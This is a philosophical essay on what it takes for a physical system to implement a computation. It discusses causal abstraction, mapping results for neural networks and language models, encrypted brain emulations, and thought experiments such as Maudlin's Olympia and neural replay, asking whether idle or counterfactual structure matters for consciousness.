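Chalmers's strong conditionals concern what a system would do if its parts were in other states. An experimenter can test them by intervention, setting a part to a chosen value from outside and seeing what changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a definition of implementation on such tests. They use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. They offer their definition as a more exact version of the idea that a system must mirror the causal structure of the computation it implements.

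### Intervening first or translating first

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. Let L be a detailed model of a physical system and H a model of the computation. We need a map τ, which turns settings of L's variables into settings of H's, and a map ω, which turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

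τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)),

where Run gives the values that result when the model runs. We can intervene on the system and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the computation, and we get the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple computation for the task has three variables besides its inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

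A small neural network, simplified from theirs, can do the same task. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and ReLU(n) stands for n if n is positive and 0 otherwise:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

We map the network to the computation by letting B₁ be 1 if h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and 0 if exactly one of them is 1. B₂ depends on h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C is 1 if y is 0. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0, so that the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The table compares the network and the computation as we intervene:

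| Intervention | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Set h₃ and h₄ as if the second pair matched | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Set h₁ and h₂ as if the first pair differed | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

In every row, translating y gives the value of C that the computation requires. No input produces the state h₃ = h₄ = 1, so the map has no entry for it, and an intervention that forces the network into that state counts neither for nor against the mapping.

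Here each variable of the computation has its own units in the network, much as Chalmers wanted a separate region for each component. Geiger and colleagues call this a constructive abstraction. Networks that learn a task rarely have such separate units. In earlier work on a network trained on this task, Geiger and others found no units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but they did find the computation after rotating the space of the network's activations, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of many units. Under the 2025 definition, one may therefore first apply a translation, meaning any permitted one-to-one redescription of the system's variables, and then look for a constructive abstraction.

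A translation can map a computation onto a circuit that is organised quite differently. In a second circuit, part D₁ checks whether the first pair matches, while part D₂ looks at all four inputs and gives the final answer. Nothing in this circuit compares the second pair on its own. But D₁ and D₂ have the same value exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ agree". This translation is one-to-one, and under it the circuit carries out the original computation. However, the interventions become odd. To set B₁ to 1, we must fix D₁ at 1 and also give D₂ a new rule that depends only on the second pair. Whether the second circuit implements the computation depends on which translations we permit.

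### Every network, every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we permit all translations, a neural network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as sentences do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
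- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The last assumption requires the algorithm and the network to agree in their outputs, so the theorem doesn't imply that a chess program also counts as a weather-forecasting program. It does remove any difference between the internal processes that could produce the same outputs. This is the form of Putnam's result that threatened to collapse functionalism into behaviourism.

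The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The inputs can be listed, so the activation patterns they produce in a layer can be too, and there are more real numbers than items on any list. A translation can therefore give each pattern its own number in every new variable. Each new variable then encodes the whole input, so we can work out from it whatever value the algorithm should have at that point. An intervention that replaces one variable's number with its number from a different run creates a combination of numbers that no input produces. The translation assigns this combination to an otherwise unused activation pattern, chosen to make the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

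This is close to Chalmers's false implementation in which every region copies everything. The network keeps a record of its input, and whoever constructs the translation works out the algorithm. Chalmers could reply that his system would outgrow the universe, but that reply doesn't work against Sutter's network, which stays the same size because a real number can hold unlimited information. Noise blurs the later digits of a physical voltage, which limits the information it can hold, so the proof is less of a threat to physical systems than it looks.

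The experiments are harder to dismiss, because they used ordinary networks and maps that a computer could learn. The researchers ran a network on one input, used a map to translate its activations, and replaced the part that stood for a variable of the algorithm with the corresponding part from a run on another input. They then reversed the translation and let the network finish. The score was the share of new test cases in which the network's answer matched the answer the algorithm gave after the same replacement. They compared three kinds of map: one that left the units as they were, linear maps such as rotations, and flexible non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks.

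In one experiment, which used the task with two pairs, the most flexible maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models of various sizes, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names recur, then picks the other person. Among the four sizes reported, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest models ever learned the task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

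The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, which those untrained models don't, so the experiments go beyond the proof. Apparently, the maps could be used to find activations that made even an untrained model produce the right name. If a score of 100% were enough for implementation, a network that can't do a task would count as running an algorithm for it.

### What Geiger and colleagues accept

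Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They are inclined to allow any translation because they take causal explanation to be about control, and someone with the right map can intervene on the network and get exactly the result that the algorithm predicts. They also require the interventions to be modular, so that changing one variable leaves the others alone. The second circuit meets this requirement despite its odd interventions. They think the feeling that the circuit doesn't *really* compare the second pair is about which explanations are good.

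A good explanation should apply to cases beyond those already observed. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child really compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed with shapes and arrows. Failure would suggest that what we took for a representation of sameness represented, at best, only sameness among faces. A far-fetched map gives no grounds for such predictions.

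They also suggest that the maps are hard to find in practice and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true of only one algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tried. Reversible networks learned the maps for the other algorithms well. The exception stores the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its scores stayed around 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

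Their account of representation shows why this matters for experience. They hold that a state represents a property, such as two faces having the same expression, only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in doing the task, and the state can be wrong about the property. In the original computation, B₂ meets all three conditions. If we set it to 0 while both faces are smiling, the answer goes wrong in the way we would expect if the system had misjudged the faces.

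Geiger and colleagues consider it natural to say that a physical state inherits its content from the abstract variable it corresponds to. On this view, a permissive choice of maps produces too many representations. If every map is allowed, the second circuit represents whether the second pair matches, although no part of it is devoted to that question. They are willing to say that in a sense it does. The content then belongs to an operation someone could perform on the whole circuit, rather than to a state of any part.

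The problem is worse when we want to say that a network misrepresents something. Suppose a network follows an algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same. This counts as an error only if we judge the network by that algorithm, because a slightly more complicated one, with the exception built in, fits the network perfectly. To find a mistake, we must prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues justify that preference by its value for explanation and prediction.

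This is a reasonable position about cognitive science, but computational functionalists about consciousness still need a restriction on mappings that doesn't depend on an observer's purposes.

### Natural parts, linear maps and unseen cases

One could require the map to use only natural properties of the system. Chalmers doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural groupings would exclude Putnam's groupings, and trained networks suggest that the requirement could also exclude too much. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, maps that used single units unchanged usually did worst, even on networks that had learned the task, although single units look like the most natural parts of a network. If brains also spread information over many neurons, a rule that recognised only single neurons would exclude much of what brains compute.

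Linear maps are a compromise because they allow a variable to be spread over many units but leave little room for the map to do the computation. Neuroscientists often favour them because a later group of neurons can easily read information available as a weighted sum. On the largest Pythia model, linear maps scored well only as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

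That looks like the right behaviour, and Sutter and colleagues find it appealing, but they say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Some networks also appear to store information in other ways. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use the size of an activation to record a symbol's position, and language models seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle. It is also unclear what linearity has to do with experience. A map that is linear in voltage is not linear in the logarithm of voltage, so requiring a linear map already assumes a particular way of measuring the system.

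One could instead require a map to succeed on cases that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues tried this with the language models, the score was low if the test sentences used names that had not occurred in the map's training. Such a test can detect a map that has memorised names, but it does not solve the problem in general, since the maps for the task with two pairs did succeed on new inputs. Success also depends on which new cases one chooses, and a sufficiently elaborate map could be right about all of them. Success on new cases, like predicting a system's later states, is good evidence that a map was not made up afterwards, but weaker evidence about which of several successful maps fixes an experience.

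### Short maps and cheap maps

Requiring a map to have a short description would rule out Putnam's mapping for a complicated automaton, which is a long list of unrelated physical states, but it would not rule out a map from a clock. Let the clock's reading be t, and map it to the state the automaton reaches after running for t steps from its initial state. This map takes hardly more space to write down than the automaton itself, even if the clock runs for a billion steps. Under this map, the clock goes through the automaton's states in order, and a dial can supply the states that never occur, as in Chalmers's proof. If a person's whole inner life followed from an automaton without inputs, there would be a short map to it from the readings of a wristwatch.

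However, evaluating the map at t = 1,000,000 requires running the automaton for a million steps, and the clock does not reduce that work. The amount of computation needed to evaluate a map therefore seems a better test than the map's length. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) proposes such a test for the claim that a waterfall plays chess under some interpretation. Aaronson conjectures that for any program that plays chess by consulting the waterfall, another program plays equally well without it, using about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess.

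The test gives sensible results for the earlier cases. Chalmers's strip of paper fails as an implementation of the primality tester, because the map has to do the division. A clock passes as an implementation of the machine that alternates between A and B, because the map only has to distinguish odd readings from even ones. That seems harmless, since a clock really keeps count. The flexible maps for the untrained language models also look suspicious, because comparing a few names is easy and an eight-layer network may well be able to do most of it by itself.

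The test has weaknesses. Aaronson offers only a conjecture, and computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem has no shortcut. The test is also a matter of degree, because a map might do a tenth or half of the work, and nobody has said how much it can do before the system no longer implements the computation. An experience presumably doesn't fade in and out depending on how hard it is to decode. The test is also hard to apply to a computation that takes only one step, because there is hardly any work to save.

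### An emulation that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption makes a harder case, because the causal process is intact and only the map is difficult to find. It is a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The original circuit for the task with two pairs can illustrate the principle. We choose a secret key of four bits and flip each input whose key bit is 1. With inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 and key 1, 0, 0, 0, the circuit receives 0, 1, 1, 0:

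| | Inputs | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted run | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Encrypted run | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decrypted with the key | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We decrypt B₁ by flipping it if the first two key bits differ, and B₂ by flipping it if the last two differ. We decrypt C by flipping it if the key contains an odd number of 1s. The circuit has computed the right answer without containing the inputs in readable form. Practical schemes replace each bit with a long string of numbers, which lets them handle every kind of gate, not only comparisons.

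Suppose a computer runs an emulation of a human brain under such a scheme. Each step of the unencrypted emulation has a counterpart in the encrypted one. If an engineer replaces one encrypted value with an encryption of a different value, the decrypted results change as the unencrypted emulation's results would. The machine therefore passes the tests of causal abstraction with decryption as the map. An onlooker without the key might recognise the emulation program, but could not find out in any feasible time whether the emulated person was seeing a red ball or had a toothache.

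Whether an encrypted emulation passes the test of computational effort depends on whether the key is available. With the key, decryption is fast and takes no longer when the emulation has run for an hour than when it has run for a second, so the machine has clearly done the computation. Without the key, no feasible program gains anything from consulting the machine. If the test required that somebody be able to read the machine, burning the only copy of the key would end the emulated person's toothache without changing anything in the computer. The experience would then depend on an outside object, so it is better to require only that an efficient map exist, whether or not anyone can find it. A decryption program with the key written into it is such a map. The encrypted emulation therefore passes this version of the test, and if computational functionalism is right, the emulated person has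 the same experiences as before encryption.

In the four-bit example, all sixteen possible keys decrypt the run into a consistent run of the same circuit, though with different inputs. All the resulting maps are easy to compute and give the right results under intervention. In practical encryption schemes, a wrong key almost always yields noise. But when a computation has symmetries like those in the example, requiring the map to preserve causal structure and be easy to compute does not determine which of the computation's states the system is in.

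### Intrinsic computational functionalism

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) aim to describe computational properties that a system has in itself. They propose two conditions that any such property must meet to matter for consciousness. First, it must stay the same under every relabelling that preserves the system's transitions and its responses to intervention. Second, it must depend on several variables that constrain one another, and their organisation must show in how the system responds when those variables are changed.

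A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, meets the first condition and responds lawfully to a change of temperature, but it fails the second because a single variable isn't an organisation. A Hopfield network, whose connected nodes settle into one of several stored patterns, meets both. A small disturbance dies away, and a large one sends the network into another pattern. Renaming the nodes doesn't change this behaviour. A lookup table with the same inputs and outputs fails, because disturbing its entries reveals no such dynamics. Ma and Kanai don't think the Hopfield network is conscious, since they don't intend their conditions to be sufficient.

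The first condition deals well with the gate that computes AND under one labelling of its voltages and OR under the other. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use this gate to argue that computation always depends on an observer's mapping and so cannot ground consciousness. Ma and Kanai can agree that the labels are arbitrary. Under their condition, experience could not depend on whether the gate is AND or OR, but it might depend on the pattern of voltages that both descriptions share. Shagrir's gates are more difficult because the two readings divide the voltages at different points.

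Ma and Kanai distinguish naming a system's states from the prior choice of where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. They concede that scientists make this prior choice on theoretical grounds, and they don't claim that any principle within the system settles it. Once the choice is made, they say, the system's own dynamics can determine the level of detail, for example the level at which an intervention on the present state is most informative about the next. They defend the choice of variables by pointing out that it can be wrong in a way a label can't, because badly chosen variables lead scientists to predict effects that interventions then fail to produce.

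That defence rules out bad variables, but it can leave more than one good set. We can describe the second circuit with D₁ and D₂ or with B₁ and B₂, and both descriptions correctly predict the result of every intervention. Only one of them has a variable that tracks whether the second pair matches. Choosing the right level of detail doesn't settle which to use. The descriptions translate one-to-one, so a measure computed over whole states gives them the same score. We could insist on D₁ and D₂ because they are separate pieces of hardware, but that brings back the demand for natural parts and its difficulties with distributed information.

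A sequel, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), makes the dependence explicit. An earlier proposal by Kanai and Ma had treated two internal states as the same whenever every future series of inputs would lead to the same outputs. The sequel calls the resulting structure "observer-independent once the interface is fixed", but says it captures only behaviour at that interface. Chalmers's zero-printer and his primality tester, for instance, would count as the same one-state machine. The sequel therefore adds readouts and interventions beyond the ordinary outputs and inputs. These can distinguish the two machines, but somebody has to decide which ones to include.

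Bishop and Nasuto similarly object that theories grounding computation in physical mechanisms narrow the choice of descriptions without removing it. They seem right about that, but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that computation is only ever a description that an observer gives. Both descriptions of the second circuit are true whether or not anyone has thought of them, and so are the facts about what would happen under each intervention. Intrinsic computational functionalism removes the arbitrary choice of labels but still leaves a choice of variables. Experiments rule out many candidates for these variables but can leave more than one. If the remaining candidates imply different experiences, the theory needs a further rule to select among them.

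## Recordings and idle parts: does causal structure matter when it is not used?

Causal definitions of implementation use counterfactuals to distinguish a circuit from a rock that goes through the same sequence of states. But an experience happens at a particular time, and it is hard to see how a part of the brain that does nothing during that time could affect it.

Suppose a woman looks at a red ball for one second, during which some of her neurons neither fire nor influence any other neuron. If those neurons vanished for that second, the others would fire as before and she would still say that the ball looks red. But different counterfactuals would be true of her brain, so it would no longer implement the same automaton. St Jules (2022), in *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, raises the same worry about a victim of torture whose unused neurons disappear: "Would you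 be screaming and begging, but unconscious?" If we avoid this result by ignoring counterfactuals, a rock would again seem to count as implementing the automaton. St Jules concludes that every theory of consciousness has absurd consequences.

### Maudlin's machine

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this worry into an argument against computational theories of consciousness. He argues that three claims can't all be true:

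- **Sufficiency.** For any conscious state, there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input has the state while it does so.
- **Necessity.** A system has a conscious state only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience.** What a system experiences during a period depends entirely on its physical activity during that period.

Computational theories are committed to sufficiency and necessity. Maudlin supports supervenience by pointing out that experiences occur at particular times, such as a toothache at 12:05, and that stimulating part of the brain can produce an experience at that moment. He needs only a modest consequence of supervenience, that an object with no causal contact with a system can't create or destroy an experience in it.

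His example is a Turing machine, which reads and changes symbols on a tape, one place at a time. A table of rules determines what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters next, given its present state and the symbol it reads. Maudlin imagines a clockwork Turing machine called Klara that runs the program for some experience, say a toothache. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Maudlin then asks how little physical activity a machine needs to run the same program on the same tape. He builds a second machine, Olympia, as follows:

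1. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them on this run. If Klara returns to a trough, he places another one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
2. He adds an armature with a hose, which moves along the row and fills or empties each trough exactly as Klara would. The armature takes no account of what is in the troughs.
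3. He fits each trough with a float, fixed at the level the water will have when the armature arrives. The armature releases the float as it passes. On this run the float is already at the right level, so it stays still.
4. Beside each trough he puts a copy of Klara, stopped in the state that Klara would be in at that step. A block of wood between the gears keeps it from moving, and a chain connects the block to the float. If the water is not at the expected level, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and another chain stops the armature.

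One further copy of Klara continues the program if the armature reaches the end of the row. A run of four steps might look like this:

| Step | Trough when the armature arrives | What the armature does | What would happen if the water level were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | empties it | the float drops and releases the copy in state S₀ |
| 1 | full | leaves it alone | the float drops and releases the copy in state S₁ |
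| 2 | empty | fills it | the float rises and releases the copy in state S₂ |
| 3 | empty (a pipe joins it to the trough from step 0) | fills it | the float rises and releases the copy in state S₃ |

Without the copies of Klara, the armature would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. A computational theory must therefore deny that this version of Olympia has a toothache. With the copies in place, Olympia does what the program requires for every possible tape. Maudlin counts Olympia as being in a given state if a released copy of Klara is in that state or the armature is passing the trough for it. All the counterfactuals in the program are then true of Olympia, so by sufficiency it has a toothache.

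However, when Olympia runs on the original tape, only the armature and the latches move, so the physical activity is the same as it would be without the copies of Klara and the chains. Supervenience then implies that the armature alone would have the toothache too, which contradicts necessity.

### Second blocks and rusty chains

A computational theorist might reply that removing so much machinery must change the physical activity. Maudlin therefore describes two smaller changes. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara so that it doesn't touch them. If a float released a copy, its gears would now jam, so Olympia no longer satisfies the program's counterfactuals and, on the computational theory, feels nothing. In the second, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. On the computational theory, Olympia's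 toothaches then stop, although all the moving parts move as before.

Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that a difference in counterfactuals is not itself a difference in physical activity. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, although its path would have been different if we had launched it towards the missing pins. This argument seems right, because anyone who insists that the missing pins change what the ball is doing has changed the meaning of "activity" to save the theory.

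A stricter definition of implementation might exclude Olympia. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions does not obviously exclude it, because each trough is a separate region. His suggestion that a uniform mechanism should underlie all transitions would, since Olympia uses the armature for one tape and clockwork for every other. But Maudlin also applies his argument to brains. He imagines two identical recordings of every neuron in a person's brain, made before and after someone cut a synapse that carried no signal during either recording. We would naturally infer that the person had the same experience both times. On the computational theory, the cut might have removed the experience, and we could not attribute that result to an odd mechanism like Olympia's.

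Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations, and that a computational theory remains possible once we distinguish them. That may be true, but someone who ties experience to an actual computation still has to explain what makes a series of events a computation. If the explanation depends on what the system would have done with other inputs, Olympia's idle machinery matters again.

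Maudlin does not think counterfactuals are irrelevant to consciousness. He allows that consciousness may require a certain computational structure, but adds that the system's physical activity must directly support the counterfactuals. Olympia does not meet this condition, though the brain may.

### Removing a robot's unused branches

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, asks us to suppose that a robot's program gives it experiences. The robot looks at an unchanging red square and repeatedly reports its colour. The program has many branches, and the input determines which ones run. Because the input is constant, the same branches run every time. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time, until the program is a single sequence of steps.

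If counterfactuals mattered, the robot's experience of bright red would have to change at some point in this process. Yet neighbouring robots in the series differ only in a part of the program that neither runs. Bishop finds it implausible that such a difference could affect experience, so he concludes that the last robot sees red as the first did. Putnam's method can map a single sequence of states onto any open physical system, so Bishop infers that a rock would have the experience too. He takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

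Bishop adapted his argument from one Chalmers uses to support functionalism. In Chalmers's version, someone replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond as the neurons would in every circumstance, so the person can still notice things, answer questions and change their mind. Bishop reports that Chalmers rejects the adapted version because the last robot is not sensitive to its input and merely acts "like a clockwork toy". It would say "red" in front of a blue square or in the middle of a fire, so its reports are no evidence of what it sees, and the robot does not look much like a cognitive system.

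Bishop replies that insensitivity can't be what matters. Suppose a fault leaves the original robot's camera memory stuck on a picture of a red square, so that it says "red" whatever is in front of it. Its program is still intact and reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same, much as a person can hallucinate something red.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the fault only cuts the robot off from the outside world, and its program would still respond differently if the stored picture changed. Chalmers can count the stored picture as the input, just as he moves the inputs inward for a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed.

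The step from the robot to the rock is also doubtful. In the robot with no branches, each state of the computer still causes the next through the computer's ordinary operation. Putnam's rock has nothing comparable, only a list that sorts its states after the fact. One could accept that the robot with no branches sees red and still deny that the rock does.

### The partial-brain argument

Mallah offers computational theorists a different reply to Bishop. In arguments that replace a brain's parts one by one, the premise is that the person can't notice any change, because the rest of the brain works as before. The conclusion is that the person's experience does not change. Mallah thinks the conclusion does not follow from the premise.

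He imagines removing pieces of a brain without replacing them. An outside source, by extraordinary luck or by prediction, sends the remaining brain exactly the signals that the missing pieces would have sent. The remaining brain therefore works as it did before, and the person can never make a mental note that anything is missing. Yet near the end only a few neurons remain, too few to support any cognition, so the person's experience must have shrunk along the way. Colour vision, for instance, must have gone by the time the parts responsible for it were removed.

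So experience can diminish without the person being able to tell. Mallah concludes that the same could happen to Bishop's robot as it loses its branches, even though it keeps reporting red.

The partial-brain argument undermines any inference from unchanged reports to unchanged experience, but it does not fully answer Bishop. Mallah removes pieces of brain that were active, so it is clear why experience shrinks, whereas Bishop removes pieces of program that never run and can still ask how their absence could make a difference. Mallah accepts that his argument also deprives computationalism of some support. If people are such poor judges of their own experience, Chalmers's thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips no longer shows that experience survives in a silicon brain.

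### Neurons that fire without causing one another to fire

Removing the connections between active parts is a more drastic change than removing idle parts. Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981) describes a brain that loses its connections in stages. In Maudlin's summary, someone first stretches the connections between the neurons, so that the brain covers more space but works as before. Longer connections would delay the signals, so someone then cuts them and fits every neuron with an "impulse cartridge", which stimulates it whenever a signal would have arrived. Finally, someone spreads the neurons across the universe. If an experience requires only that the right neurons fire in the right pattern, these scattered neurons still have it, a conclusion Zuboff considers unacceptable.

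Maudlin thinks the story helps computational theories. In a connected brain it may be true that if neuron A had not fired, neuron B would not have fired either. With cartridges, B fires whatever A does. The scattered neurons therefore no longer run the brain's program, and a theory with a causal requirement can deny that they have any experience. Maudlin adds that a neuron's place in a pattern of activity depends on its causal role, so without such roles the scattered neurons don't even have the brain's pattern of activity.

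Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) rework Zuboff's story in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, using techniques that neuroscientists already use on small numbers of neurons. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while instruments record every impulse in her brain. The experimenters then play the recording back into the same neurons with a voltage clamp, a device that holds a neuron at any chosen voltage and overrides all other influences on it. At each stage, Gidon and colleagues ask whether she still sees green.

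| Stage | What the experimenters do | Assumption that the stage tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | They force each neuron to repeat its recorded voltages | The firing of neurons is enough for experience, whatever makes them fire |
| Blocked synapses | They also use light to close the receptors at every synapse | Synapses matter only because of their effect on firing |
| Surgical cut | They cut the visual cortex free but leave it in place | Physical separation matters no more than blocked synapses |
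| Removal | They take the visual cortex out of her head and continue the replay | The distance between neurons doesn't matter |

The replay also drives the neurons that control the woman's hand, so she presses the button throughout, and we can't tell from her report whether she still sees green. Someone who says that she does still see green after the removal has no obvious reason to object to further cuts, and ends up accepting that Zuboff's scattered neurons are conscious.

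Gidon and colleagues argue that several leading theories give no reason to think she loses consciousness earlier. Global neuronal workspace theory ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain, and recurrent processing theory ties it to feedback between areas of the cortex. A replay can reproduce either pattern of activity. Under theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field, she could lose consciousness at the removal, because it alters the field. Integrated information theory, which requires the neurons to affect one another, implies that she loses consciousness as soon as the replay begins.

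They also compare the brain with the heart. If experimenters replayed recorded activity into every heart cell, the heart would still pump blood, so they ask why a replayed brain would not produce experience. A causal theorist can fairly reply that pumping consists in what the heart does to the blood, whatever makes its cells contract, but that experience may be more like a conversation. Two tape recorders can reproduce both sides of a conversation without either side answering the other.

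Unlike Maudlin's thought experiment, this one changes the actual causes of the activity. During an ordinary experience, neuron B fires because neuron A did, but during the replay it fires because of the clamp. This difference remains even if we ignore everything that might have happened but didn't. We can therefore deny that the woman sees green during the replay without saying that idle parts affect experience.

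Gidon and colleagues see a practical consequence for visual prostheses. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already produce visual experiences in blind people. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, stimulating more and more neurons should eventually make these experiences poorer instead of richer.

### A clamp that does nothing

In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the same three researchers simulate a replay that leaves the actual causes unchanged. Their artificial visual system has two input nodes and five cortical neurons that excite one another. Green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates at most one node, which is enough to make only one of the five neurons fire.

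The researchers recorded the response to green light and played it back with a clamp that works by correction. The clamp compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if they differ:

| Light | Neurons that fire without the clamp | Neurons that fire with the clamp | What the clamp adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | all five | the input from both nodes |
| red | one | all five | the input from the missing node |
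| green | all five | all five | nothing |

When the light is green, the input nodes and the other neurons cause every neuron to fire, just as they would without the clamp. But the clamp prevents the system from responding differently to red light, so it removes the system's counterfactual responses without changing its activity. The researchers take this as a challenge to the view that consciousness arises from computation.

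A reader of St Jules's essay gives an example without electrodes. Someone predicts a person's behaviour perfectly and sets hidden cameras to trigger a bomb if the person ever departs from the prediction. The person never does, and it would be very odd if the cameras made them unconscious.

Mallah has a good reply to such cases. He considers a computer in a "straightjacket", an outside monitor that would correct any departure from a fixed sequence. He leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats its actions as inputs to the computer. The computer then implements a slightly different computation, with extra inputs that change nothing on this occasion. We can likewise treat the clamp's current as an input to the five neurons. As long as that input is zero, they would respond to red light normally, so they keep their causal structure and only their surroundings have changed.

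It is less clear how far this reply extends. Mallah also suggests that a machine that works for some inputs but halts for others, like a computer with a fuse that might blow, may have the same experience as a machine that never halts. But Olympia with metal between its gears halts for every tape except one. Mallah does not say how many cases can fail before two computations are too distantly related to give the same experience.

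Mallah does exclude some systems that only appear to compute. Suppose a set of switches happens to show the right answer to a calculation, and a man called Bob would reset them correctly if the question were different, but he never comes. The position of the switches does not depend on the question, so Mallah counts this as a trivial computation. Olympia's armature seems similar, with the copies of Klara in Bob's place.

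Yet Mallah accepts that inactive machinery can matter in Maudlin's example. He points out that idle parts still obey the laws of motion, even when the forces on them cancel out, and so still have "if-then" properties. The philosopher Derek Shiller similarly replies to St Jules that not firing is also something a neuron does. St Jules answers that empty space could play the same part in the actual sequence of events. That answer seems hard to reject when removing the neuron would affect nothing else.

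### Putting the counterfactuals in the active parts

Colin Klein's *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (2008) tries to respect both intuitions. Klein bases computation on the dispositions of the active material, meaning how it tends to behave under certain conditions. For example, a NOT gate that has just turned 0 into 1 would have turned 1 into 0, and this fact about the gate doesn't depend on idle machinery elsewhere. On Klein's account, a system can therefore run a program on some inputs without having the structure that other inputs would require.

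This gives sensible results for Olympia. The armature has no disposition to respond to the water in the troughs, so it does not perform Klara's computation. The copies of Klara hung beside it make no difference, and neither do the pieces of metal or the rust. The account also suggests a reply to Bishop. Deleting part of a program that lies beyond a branch leaves the active steps unchanged. Replacing the branch itself with a step that ignores the input changes one of the active steps, and enough such changes could affect the experience.

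Gary Bartlett's *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012) argues that Klein's defence of computational theories fails and that they still face a dilemma. If a computational theory does not require sensitivity to inputs, it leads to panpsychism, because even rocks and pails of water perform the computations that are supposedly enough for a mind. If it does require sensitivity to inputs, it is incompatible with the claim that experience depends only on physical activity.

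One difficulty for Klein's approach is that an active part may owe its dispositions to smaller, idle parts. A gate contains several transistors, and some of them may carry no current when the input is 0. If we remove such a transistor while the input is 0, the gate's output stays the same, but the gate would no longer respond correctly to 1. Maudlin's question about the copies of Klara then arises again inside the gate. A theorist could reply that only whole gates or whole neurons matter, but would need a reason to stop at that level. Intrinsic computational functionalism needs a similar reason for its choice of variables.

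### A brain with its unused connections blocked

Suppose that while the woman looks at the red ball, a drug blocks certain synapses in her brain for one second. By luck, it blocks exactly those that would have carried no signal in that second. All her neurons fire as they would have without the drug. She says that the ball is red, and the next day she remembers seeing it.

On Chalmers's definition, her brain stops implementing its usual automaton for that second, because many of the automaton's rules for states that do not occur are no longer true of her brain. She could still see the ball, though, because Chalmers claims only that the right automaton is sufficient for having a mind, and other automata may be sufficient too. Her blocked brain implements a simpler automaton, and a defender can say that it gives her the same experience. But the defender must then explain which automata give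 the same experience, and how many possible responses her brain can lose before that experience changes.

A defender who thinks the subject needs her usual automaton must say that her experience changed or stopped for a second and that she misremembers it. Mallah's partial-brain argument shows that this position is coherent. Proponents of integrated information theory accept a similar consequence, since the theory treats a disabled neuron differently from one that is merely silent. However, neither the subject's behaviour nor a recording of her neurons' firing could reveal the change. The defender must also give up the claim that the subject's experience depends only on what happens in her brain at the time.

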